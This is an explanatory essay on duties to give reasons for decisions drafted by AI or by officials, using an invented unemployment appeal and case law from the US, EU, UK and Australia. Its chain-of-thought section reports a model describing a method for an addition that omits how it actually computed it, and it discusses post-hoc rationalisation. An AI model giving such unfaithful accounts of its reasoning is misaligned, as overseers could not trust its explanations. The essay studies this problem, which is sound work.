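# Requiring human and AI decision-makers to state their reasoning, constraints and uncertainty

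## What it means to state reasoning, constraints and uncertainty

Courts, benefit agencies, arbitrators and examiners all adjudicate, which means they apply a rule or standard to the facts of one case and announce a result. Often they must also explain the decision in writing. Some recent proposals extend that duty to AI systems and say that whoever decides should also report what limited the decision and how sure they were. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), a blueprint for governing AI systems, would attach a record to every action a system takes, giving the claim, the evidence, the level of uncertainty and the policy or rule behind it.

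An evaluator is any person or AI system that gives a verdict, whether alone, on a panel or as the drafter for someone else. A statement of reasons is an evaluator's account of why it decided as it did. A constraint is anything other than the merits of the case that limited the decision, such as a binding rule, an instruction, a missing document, or a lack of time or tools.

"Narrative transparency" is a loose label for the whole requirement. Neither lawyers nor computer scientists have settled what the phrase means, in good part because "transparency" is itself unclear. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, complain that regulators, companies and researchers use the word in so many senses that it cannot state a policy aim by itself, and that they talk past each other as a result. "Narrative" is better grounded. The legal scholar Pasquale (2025), in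 *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, treats accountability as fundamentally narrative, because an accountable official gives an account of how and why the state acted. A citizen who can see the facts and the refusal wants to know how one led to the other.

Judges in His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales, now have Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot on their own platform. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), AI tools are spreading through the justice system faster than independent evidence is accumulating about how they affect the people the system serves.

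### A benefit appeal

Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have an AI tool read the transcript and documents from an unemployment benefit hearing and recommend a ruling. The department hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee, the official who decides such appeals, reviews each recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

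A similar invented case illustrates the terms. Ruth Dunn picks orders in a warehouse. Her employer moves her from days to nights, she leaves after a week, and the agency refuses her unemployment benefit. She appeals. In this imaginary state, a worker who quits gets nothing unless she had good cause, and a change of shift counts as good cause only if she first told her employer about the problem and gave them a chance to fix it. At the hearing, Dunn testifies that she told her supervisor she had no childcare at night. The supervisor denies it. Her resignation letter does not mention childcare. She has a screenshot of a text message to the supervisor about childcare, but it does not show the date.

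A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, drafts a refusal based on the file. The referee who held the hearing reads the draft and signs it. Fully candid statements from both might read as follows.

| | The AI system's draft | The referee who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Dunn left by choice. The supervisor denies hearing about childcare, and the resignation letter does not mention it. The undated message does not prove that she raised the problem before she left. She therefore lacked good cause. | I believed the supervisor. Dunn gave two different accounts of when she sent the message. I read the rule as the draft does. |
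| Constraints | Instructions confine the draft to the transcript, the exhibits and the agency's template. Two passages of Dunn's testimony are inaudible in the transcript. The system has no access to the recording and no means of finding the message's date. | The statute and the agency's earlier rulings bind me. I had eleven other appeals that day and ten minutes for this one. I read the draft before the transcript and did not replay the recording. |
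| Uncertainty | Confidence that refusal is correct: 80 per cent. The weakest finding is that Dunn never raised the problem. A date on the message could reverse it. | I am sure about the rule. Whether she told the supervisor was a close call, and another referee might have believed her. |

Real decisions contain the top row and little of the rest. In Kentucky, a referee sets out the facts, the reasons and the result, according to the Kentucky Career Center's *The Decision*. The *Washington Administrative Code* requires numbered findings of fact and numbered conclusions of law, with citations to the statutes and rules behind them, so decisions there state legal constraints, but not constraints like the ten minutes. Custom discourages stating uncertainty. *Decision Writing Tips*, a guide for people who write unemployment appeal decisions, advises on findings of fact: "Eliminate equivocation;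 pick a side." This is understandable, because a referee who included the bottom right-hand cell in a real decision would give Dunn an argument for her next appeal.

A figure like the draft's 80 per cent is meaningful only across many cases. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the evaluator is right. Of a hundred drafts marked 80 per cent, about eighty should be correct. If only sixty are, the system is overconfident, even if each draft looks sensible. Dunn's case alone cannot show whether the system is well calibrated. If her phone company later shows that she sent the message before she resigned, the referee who signed will have shown over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI recommendation.

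### Justification and causal explanation

The question "Why did Dunn lose?" can be answered with a justification or a causal explanation. A justification gives the considerations that show a decision to be right, whether or not they caused it. A causal explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. People often switch between the two, usually without harm, because we expect a competent official to decide on the grounds that make the decision right.

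A decision can be correct even if its stated reasoning omits one of its causes. Suppose an engineer runs Dunn's file through the system again with her text message placed before the resignation letter, and the draft now comes out in her favour. The order of the exhibits was then one of the causes of the refusal, though the original draft doesn't mention it. The refusal might still be correct, because the way the software works has no bearing on whether Dunn spoke to her supervisor at the warehouse.

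A true causal explanation can also fail to justify a decision. If the system leaned towards refusal because people with short service usually lose such appeals, that would explain its output but tell Dunn nothing about whether she had good cause. Even if short service predicted failure to warn the employer fairly well, she would still need someone to identify the fact in her own case that the rule depends on.

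The same is true of referees. Our referee may have believed the supervisor partly because he was the last witness before lunch. Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that an explanation in administrative law exists to justify a decision and the process behind it. They say the motives and causes behind an official's decision may have no connection with its legal justification.

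Two further terms depend on this distinction. A rationalisation is a plausible account made to fit a decision that had other causes. It can still be a good argument; the draft's case against Dunn could be both legally sound and a rationalisation. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they worked together, even if it doesn't list every computation.

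A justification may seem adequate in a single case without revealing unequal treatment across cases. For example, the system might accept a same-day warning from office staff but expect a week's notice from warehouse staff. Either standard is defensible, so each refusal seems reasonable by itself. Someone has to compare cases to find the unequal treatment, and even then the comparison doesn't show what in the system caused it.

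### Reasons written before and after a decision

Reasons that an evaluator writes before deciding can still change the decision. For example, a referee who writes findings one at a time may discover that the third cannot be justified, and allow the appeal after all. A referee who decides first and then writes is looking for support for that decision, and the reasons written afterwards cannot have influenced it. Writing the reasons first does not guarantee that they will affect the decision, since people often make up their minds well before they start writing.

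The same question arises for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build them. A model consists of layers of simple connected units. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the strength of the connections until the output improves, and the patterns the model picks up come from the data, not from a programmer. The user then supplies input text, called a prompt, and the model produces a continuation. A lawyer who wants the ground for refusing Dunn therefore can't look it up in the code, because nobody wrote a line about childcare and night shifts.

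A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. Each line becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so the intermediate steps can help it reach the answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the thinking.

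Bengio and colleagues print two responses to a riddle that show the difference between reasoning before an answer and reasoning after it. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A system without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then fitted every clue to it, explaining that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. This explanation is fluent but completely unconvincing. A system with a chain of thought tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean.

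An explanation requested afterwards is different again, because it is new text. If the referee asks why the system refused Dunn's appeal, the model receives the file, the draft and the question as a new prompt and writes a response. That response may match what happened earlier, or it may just be what a reader would expect. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers traced the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, used to add 36 and 59. The model reached the correct sum by combining ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described a valid method, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup table.

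Chalmers makes the related point that if a system does not reason in text, a chain of thought that someone generates for it plays no role in the system. A chain of thought written before the answer could at least affect that answer. Whether it faithfully reflects the process that produced the answer is a separate question for experiments.

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect or predict a given behaviour from a model's reasoning text. Even an unfaithful or incomplete text may be good enough for this. Suppose the agency wants to know whether nationality affects its drafts. If the reasoning text mentions nationality whenever it makes a difference, an inspector can catch the problem, even if the text leaves out much else.

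### Who reads the statement

*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, argues that transparency is always "transparency *for someone*" and depends on what that person needs to know and is accountable for. Dunn's case has three such readers.

Dunn wants to know which fact lost her the appeal and what would have changed the result. Telling her to get the date of the message from her phone company would help her more than any description of the model. A higher tribunal or court reviewing the decision has to check it against the law and the record. *When and How Is a Hearing Decision Made?*, MassLegalServices' guide to unemployment appeals in Massachusetts, explains that a decision there needs findings on each critical issue, because otherwise the court cannot tell whether sound reasoning and fact-finding support it.

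The overseer of the system, perhaps an auditor or the agency's own technical staff, cares about how it handles cases overall. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows from the way umpires rule on moves in wargames, proposes an "adjudication statement" to accompany any AI-judged result. It would identify the exact model, its settings and the software around it. It would also give the size of any human audit, how often the auditors disagreed, and the number of graded items behind each headline conclusion. Where a single AI judge made the rulings, it would add the share that change when another developer's model grades the same items. The software is included because switching it changed 5 per cent of outcomes under one method of judging, although there were no repeat runs to separate that effect from noise. Dunn could do nothing with such a document, and the overseer could learn little from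 her decision letter about how the system generally behaves.

### The Information Commissioner's types of explanation

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, publishes guidance for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions. Its *What goes into an explanation?* sorts these needs mainly into process and outcome. A process-based explanation demonstrates good governance in the system's design and use. In Dunn's case, it would cover how the agency tested the drafting tool, who approved it and how it trains referees to avoid relying on it. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for one decision in plain language, which here means explaining why the appeal failed. Where a person is meaningfully involved, the organisation must also explain how and why that person, given the AI output, reached their judgement.

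Across that line the ICO sets six types of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons that led to the decision, in accessible terms.
- Responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data: what information went into the decision, and how the system used it.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to keep decisions unbiased, and whether this person received equitable treatment.
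- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- Impact: how it considered and monitors the effects on individuals and society.

Most types have a process side and an outcome side, though responsibility is almost all process. For data, the process side covers how the developer gathered and checked the training material, and the outcome side covers which exhibits the system had as input when it drafted Dunn's refusal.

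The guidance does not separate justification from causal explanation. Its primary aim is to justify a result to the person affected, but its "rationale" type covers how the system behaved to reach that result. None of the six types deals specifically with how sure the evaluator was in a particular case, or with the limits it worked under. An organisation could report the inaudible passages under "data" and the 80 per cent under "safety and performance", but it would have to think of this itself.

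### Five views of the requirement

Five views divide the people who write about this requirement.

- Every decision-maker owes reasons, human or machine, a position that Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* finds in European rules that hold automated decisions to standards of fairness, including a right to an explanation.
- A responsible person must form the reasons, and a signature under machine-written ones is not enough, as Pasquale maintains.
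- Machines should not face a stricter test than people, so that what counts, for Slosser and Olsen, is the quality of the justifying reasons and not the inner workings of whoever or whatever supplies them.
- A model's stated reasoning does not, without further checks, explain its output, which is the position of Barez and colleagues.
- Incomplete stated reasoning is still useful, a view that draws on Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, who hold that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning every hint that influenced the answer.

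## The view that every decision-maker owes reasons

Ruth Dunn loses the same weeks of benefit whether a referee or a language model writes the refusal, and the case for holding machines to the same duty as officials starts from that fact. The duty to give reasons comes with the power to take something away from a person, and an agency has just as much of that power after it automates its decisions. If automation ended the duty, any agency could avoid giving reasons by buying software.

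Software might make the duty to give reasons easier to perform. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out that engineers can build automated systems to leave a good audit trail, which would help citizens and reviewers understand how an authority used its power. A referee who decided forty appeals last month may not remember each one. A log of inputs and outputs provides more than most referees could reconstruct, although it is not yet a statement of reasons.

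The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, has adopted this view for its courts. Its October 2024 guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, require any AI tool that courts use to provide understandable explanations for its output. The Council compares this to the requirement that judges explain their decisions.

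### What reasons are for

Having to give reasons disciplines the person who decides. A referee who knows she must write findings has a motive to look for them before she decides, and if she favours some people over others, her written decisions may reveal it. A language model has no reputation to protect, so the requirement has to discipline the agency that uses it. Managers who know they will have to explain a system's refusals have a motive to choose a system they can explain, and to test it before it affects anyone's benefits.

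Reasons also let the person contest the decision. If Dunn's letter says only that she lacked good cause, she can't tell whether to look for a witness, a document or a lawyer, but if it says the undated message was the problem, she can call her phone company. Lawyers trace the duty to give reasons largely to this need, since a citizen can't challenge an official in court without knowing what to challenge.

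The court also needs the reasons, because judges who review an official's decision usually check whether it was lawful rather than decide the case afresh. They cannot tell from a bare refusal whether it was lawful. If the referee wrote that Dunn should have given a week's notice of her childcare problem, and the statute contains no such rule, a judge can see the mistake.

Finally, an explanation shows respect for the person who receives it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a test of this idea in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Explanations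 also made the process seem fairer, and feeling respected accounted for most of the link between explanation and trust.

The explanations also reduced people's intention to appeal, from 5.26 with no explanation to 4.46 for those who read how the AI worked and 4.33 for those who read how it reached its recommendation. This is welcome if the ruling was right, but the effect doesn't depend on that, and Dunn could read a considerate letter and drop an appeal that she would have won. The participants only imagined their cases, and people with real money at stake may be harder to soothe. Still, requiring explanations out of respect for people could make them less likely to contest decisions, and an agency that measures its success by how few people appeal would have no reason to notice the problem.

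### What the law requires of officials

American judges developed much of the duty to give reasons case by case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to give residents a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. The decision-maker also had to state reasons and indicate the evidence, but did not have to write a full legal opinion. The Court wanted the decision to rest on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and the written reasons were meant to show that it did.

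In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission relied on principles from earlier court rulings, but the Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers also offered grounds based on its experience of such reorganisations. The Court refused to uphold the order on those grounds because the commission had not relied on them when it decided. The commission then issued the same order again on the new grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

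Dunn's referee disbelieved her because she gave two accounts of when she sent the message, but the draft the referee signed omits them and relies on the missing date. Under *Chenery*, the agency's lawyers could not bring up the two accounts in court to defend a faulty letter. That rule does not establish that the stated reasons were the real ones, and courts seldom question officials about their thinking.

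In US law, a federal agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it doubted that people would leave the belts attached. It never explained why it did not require airbags alone, and the Court held the decision arbitrary. *State Farm* concerned a general regulation, but federal courts apply the same test to agency rulings on individual cases.

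In the European Union, the duty to give reasons has constitutional rank. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies to give reasons for their decisions, as part of everyone's right to good administration. The reasons must set out the facts and law that determined the outcome, in enough detail for the person to challenge it and for the courts to review it. The word "determined" suggests a causal explanation is required, though a court will often have little evidence besides the written reasons.

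As Sales sets out, public bodies in the United Kingdom have no general duty to give reasons. They must give them only if a statute requires it, the decision resembles a court's, or fairness demands it in the circumstances. In *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set prisoners' tariffs, the terms they must serve as punishment, had to show "how his mind is working". A tribunal that heard Dunn's appeal in London would almost certainly owe her reasons, but a council that declined to resurface her road might not.

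### The refused phone contract

European data protection law goes further than any of these because it covers private companies and specifically addresses automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because her credit standing was too low. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in them.

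Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given a customer this information, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The customer still had no explanation, so she asked another court to enforce the judgment. That court was unsure what the firm had to do to comply, and referred the question to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts.

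On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The description must let the customer understand which of her personal data the firm used, and how. Because it must cover what was "actually applied", neither a list of things that credit agencies generally consider nor a persuasive argument that she was a bad risk would be enough. The Court requires at least an outline of what produced this result, which is a causal explanation, whereas an official under *Goldberg* can usually satisfy the law with a justification.

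Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy the Court either, because it is not concise or intelligible enough by itself. A customer who received forty pages of formulas would have the complete procedure but still not know whether she was refused the contract because of her address, her age or an old unpaid bill.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The firm might report that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Its practical advantage is that the firm can test it by changing one entry and rerunning the assessment, even if nobody there fully understands the model.

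That partly answers an objection that the ethicist Douglas (2025) raises in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*. Some models are simple enough that a person can trace how they get from input to output, such as a decision tree that sorts loan applicants by income and credit history. For complex models, engineers use methods that approximate the reasoning from outside, but the approximation may be wrong, or people may trust it more than they should. Douglas concludes that the right to an explanation is feasible only for simple models, and would limit fully automated decisions to them. Running the assessment again records what the system does with the altered data, so it isn't an approximation of this kind. But it covers only the changes that somebody thought to try, and if the system is a language model, the firm would have to repeat each test many times because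 the answers can vary between runs.

A counterfactual has other weaknesses. Any of several changes might have got the application approved, and the firm chooses which to mention. The counterfactual also leaves open whether two years at an address should count at all. The phone customer cannot run the test herself, so she depends on Dun & Bradstreet to choose it, run it and report it honestly. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on how governments use algorithms, argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency create problematic relationships of dependence between AI experts, officials and the public, even though both are supposed to empower individuals.

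The Court did limit the firm's control over secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not keep laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

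The GDPR right leaves out a large class of decisions because it applies only to those based solely on automated processing. A referee signs the decision in Dunn's case, so it may fall outside the right. The Court had already narrowed this exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Whether a referee with ten minutes for the file draws strongly on the draft is a question of fact, and Dunn would struggle to prove that the referee did.

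### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right that fits Dunn better. It applies where an organisation takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, not the company that built it.

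The high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, grading students, and helping judges or arbitrators apply the law to facts. Article 86 covers every category in the annex except critical infrastructure. The right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so the phone customer would still rely on the GDPR. In some circumstances, a supplier may classify its own system as not high-risk, and a person like Dunn then has no right under Article 86 unless an authority corrects the classification.

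It is hard to tell whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the requirements for Annex III systems moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, while the Act's general start date remains 2 August 2026.

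Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter and has no start date of its own, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the system being high-risk, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is delayed, so on another reading nobody can invoke Article 86 until December 2027. The amended text supports either reading, and a court may have to choose between them.

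The literal reading is awkward because a benefits agency would owe Dunn a meaningful explanation more than a year before its supplier had to give it the information it needs to interpret the system's output. The delayed sections include the suppliers' obligation to provide this information.

### Whether the existing duty is enough

Some administrative lawyers think Europe needed no special duty to explain automated decisions, because the existing duty to give reasons was already sufficient. Danish law requires an explanation that covers the whole decision and gives its grounds truthfully. Danish officials may use stock phrases as long as they connect them to the particular case. German law has required the essential factual and legal reasons since 1976, and the French code requires a written account of the law and facts. In Britain, specific statutes impose a duty to give reasons on most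 of the officials whose decisions are challenged in court.

None of these countries requires full transparency about how an official's mind produced the decision. If a council refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, because the illness is not "serious" under the statute, the parent needs to know which conditions count as serious and why this one doesn't. A machine's draft can explain both. The law already requires fuller reasons when decisions are more serious or discretion is wider. These lawyers think that is the right way to set the standard, whereas the GDPR makes the duty depend on whether a machine decided alone, which is a poor guide to how much harm the decision does.

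They would enforce the standard with a blind comparison, modelled on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A caseworker and a machine each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official, who does not know which draft is which, picks the more convincing one and finalises it. This would show whether the machine's drafts are as good as a colleague's, but not whether they give the true grounds for the decision, as Danish law requires, because a fluent rationalisation could also do very well.

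Two other lawyers, Fink and Finck, argue in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions, but that it leaves several aspects unclear. They concluded that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote, filled these gaps.

The European Court of Human Rights requires judges to answer arguments that could change the outcome, but this duty does not require the reasoning to be correct. A judge might adopt a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, add a paragraph on each main argument, and meet the minimum without mentioning the program. One proposed remedy is for judges to disclose whether they used an AI system, at what stage, and how much of its output went into the judgment. Dunn's referee could do this in two sentences. Requiring judges to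 explain how the system works as well seems a mistake unless they can check the explanation, because otherwise the judgment would give the court's authority to the supplier's description.

Sales thinks that judicial review, the procedure English courts use to check whether official decisions are lawful, already contains many of the tools needed to check automated decisions. But it developed around officials who could explain themselves in writing. The court does not usually order the authority to disclose documents, and witnesses rarely appear. Claimants must act promptly, and normally within three months. Someone refused by an opaque system may need its code, and an expert to interpret it, before they can show an arguable case.

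Sales would therefore have courts extend the time limit more readily and admit more expert evidence. Public authorities owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to give a full account of the relevant facts and their reasoning, and Sales would apply this duty before the claim starts. If a system shows signs of going wrong across many cases, the court could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the case in hand. The court currently has no formal procedure for examining claims that involve the same algorithm together.

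English courts distrust reasons that an official first gives after someone has challenged the decision, since even an honest official may shape them to meet the challenge. Sales would keep that distrust for automated decisions. But Sales suggests in the lecture that, where no reasons accompanied the decision, courts should in principle be more willing to accept later ones from automated systems than from officials, because giving reasons immediately could make the systems slower and less efficient.

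This concession looks unwise for language models. They can write reasons in seconds, so the need for speed is a poor excuse for not having any when the decision is made. An explanation written after a challenge may also not match whatever produced the decision. Sales does want particular care where the responsible official cannot personally explain the result, as will often happen.

Even a truthful and timely letter can leave a person unable to contest a decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know why they lost, but they can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Drawing on 168 legal cases, Stewart argues that most accountability measures address only opacity and not the four other ways in which contestation fails. Dunn could receive an exemplary letter and still need the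 recording of her hearing, because two passages of her testimony are marked inaudible in the transcript.

The existing standard seems adequate for the letter itself. Dunn should get the facts, the rule and the connection between them, whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. But the standard is much weaker on everything the letter leaves out. If the system judged warehouse workers more strictly than office staff, each refusal could still satisfy Danish, German and French law. Sales warns that such bias may be very hard to detect in an opaque system until it has made enough decisions for a pattern to emerge.

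The established duties also have little to do with uncertainty. Sales comes closest to addressing it, with a list borrowed from the legal scholar Marion Oswald of things courts should check that an official has considered. These include the system's accuracy in live use, the weight to give factors the algorithm leaves out, and the uncertainty of the causal link between the inputs and the prediction. An official who had considered these could write them down, but requiring that would create a new duty.

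### Defending the inference

For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to look for signs of fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why the system had assigned a score. More than 26,000 families were wrongly accused.

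In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay based on an academic article due to appear in 2026, the Oxford law professor Cofone uses the case to argue that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions. But AI can make that duty harder to satisfy. For example, a Dutch civil servant could have reviewed a family's paperwork conscientiously, found a missing receipt and written a good letter about it. The letter would not have mentioned nationality, because the reviewer did not know that nationality had played a part in the file's selection for review.

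That letter might satisfy a duty that covers only the final decision. If the duty also covers the reasoning, the authority has to defend inferring from a family's dual nationality that it is more likely to be cheating, and show that a public body may act on that inference. Even if dual nationality had predicted errors in the forms, the authority would still have had to justify singling out families for it. No reviewer could do that from a score alone, and the software could not do it for them. The authority chose to act on the scores, so it had to find out what they were based on before it accused anyone.

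## The view that a responsible person must form the reasons

The Dutch civil servants wrote their own letters, but a language model can do that too. It can write findings, legal conclusions and a considerate last paragraph for Ruth Dunn before her referee has read the file, and the result may meet every rule about what reasons must contain. Pasquale objects that this still does not fulfil the duty to give reasons, because nobody responsible for the decision did the reasoning.

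Pasquale makes exceptions. If a camera films a car going through a red light, a computer's description of the scene is enough explanation for the ticket. Someone who applies online for a fishing licence can tolerate an automatic refusal if a person can review it fairly soon. But few official decisions are both this simple and this minor. Dunn's appeal is neither, since the decision-maker must choose which of two witnesses to believe and several weeks' income depends on the result.

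In cases like Dunn's, Pasquale wants the written reasons to reflect "authentic intellectual and emotional engagement with a case". The referee should understand what Dunn argues and how a refusal would affect her, and then answer her. A language model only predicts words, so in Pasquale's view its paragraph about childcare at night imitates what an engaged referee would have written.

One objection to this view is that officials have always had help. A judge's clerk, often a recent law graduate, may draft a whole opinion, and few people think this is improper. Pasquale replies that a clerk, unlike a model, applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk lives in, and that the comparison is irrelevant wherever the law requires the decision-maker to consider the case personally.

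The second answer is better. The first depends on what language models cannot do, so it weakens as their drafts improve. The second would hold even if the model reasoned better than any clerk. The legislature gave a referee the power to refuse benefits, and a court can overrule the referee and the agency can dismiss them. A referee who has not thought about the case has handed that power to something else.

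### Active consideration and fettering

Pasquale finds the duty to consider a case personally in Australian law. In *Tickner v Chapman*, known as the Hindmarsh Island Bridge case, First Nations women opposed a development on land they held sacred, but refused to disclose their reasons publicly. A statute required the responsible minister to consider the representations people had made. The minister relied on a summary of the key ones, and the court held that this was not enough.

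Justice Burchett wrote that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their assessment of the arguments. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations, when the statute requires the minister's own view. Lawyers now call this a duty of active consideration.

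Burchett's distinction between finding out what the arguments are and judging their worth is useful for AI tools. Under it, a program may list Dunn's exhibits and set out her argument, provided that it gets them right. If the program writes "The undated message does not prove that she raised the problem before she left", it is judging the evidence, which the distinction does not permit. A referee who signs that sentence without looking at the message has done roughly what the minister did.

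The duty has practical limits. In a later case, *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection*, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages. Pasquale would not require a minister to read them all, only to weigh the arguments that could decide the case. If there are too many cases even for that, Pasquale says, the country needs more ministers, or Parliament should let more people decide. The judges in *Carrascalao* inferred that the minister could not have considered two people's cases properly, because he had spent at most 43 minutes on both. If a system cuts the time spent on a ruling from three hours to five minutes, judges might infer the same about the person using it.

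British and Australian courts also have a rule against fettering discretion. An official who has a choice under the law may follow a policy, but not so rigidly that the facts of an individual case could never change the result. Yee-Fui Ng, whose book Pasquale is discussing, thinks people could use this rule to challenge officials who let a system's output settle the matter. The rule fits Dunn's case badly, because whether she told her supervisor is a question of fact, and referees have no discretion over facts. It would fit better if the statute let referees excuse a missing warning in cases of hardship, and a referee always followed the draft's recommendation.

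Neither doctrine would help anyone in Nevada. Ng finds no American rule against fettering, and in comparable cases American courts ask whether the agency explained its decision, not whether an official actively considered it. Pasquale notes that *State Farm* requires an agency to "articulate" its explanation, and reads the word as a hint that thought matters in American law too. That is a lot to infer from one verb. Staff write most of the explanations that federal agencies publish, and courts don't strike them down merely because the agency head didn't write them.

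The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, argues that rubber-stamping can be a deliberate design for getting good enough decisions at a tolerable cost, or a second-best response to overwork and legal constraints, rather than shirking. Suppose a statute requires a director to sign 4,000 refusals a year, which experienced staff prepare. If the director reads every file, there will be time for nothing else. Claimants may do better if the director signs most of the refusals unread and spends the time on the forty that staff have marked as difficult.

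The defence works only if the people who prepare the decisions are reliable and the director has good grounds for thinking so. An agency with a new drafting tool doesn't yet have a record of the tool's reliability. It could build one by having referees decide a sample of cases without the draft and comparing the results, but that would take some of the time the tool was meant to save.

Samaha also considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really thought about their cases, but doubts that they would work well. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them.

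### Two systems in which AI drafts and a person signs

Nevada's planned tool runs on Vertex AI Studio, a Google cloud service. It provides an analysis and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A referee who agrees only has to sign the document, but if the referee disagrees, they have to revise it and the department investigates.

The department has a good reason to investigate, since that is how it would find faults in the tool. But the arrangement makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A referee with eleven other appeals that day will notice the difference, and in a close case like Dunn's it could be enough to change the decision.

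An error may also be hard to undo. Experts told the news site Ars Technica that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Courts defer to referees on facts and credibility because the referee heard the witnesses. If the tool's finding that Dunn is not believable rests on a transcript with two inaudible passages, and the referee signs it without thinking about it, the court will defer to the tool's judgment rather than a person's.

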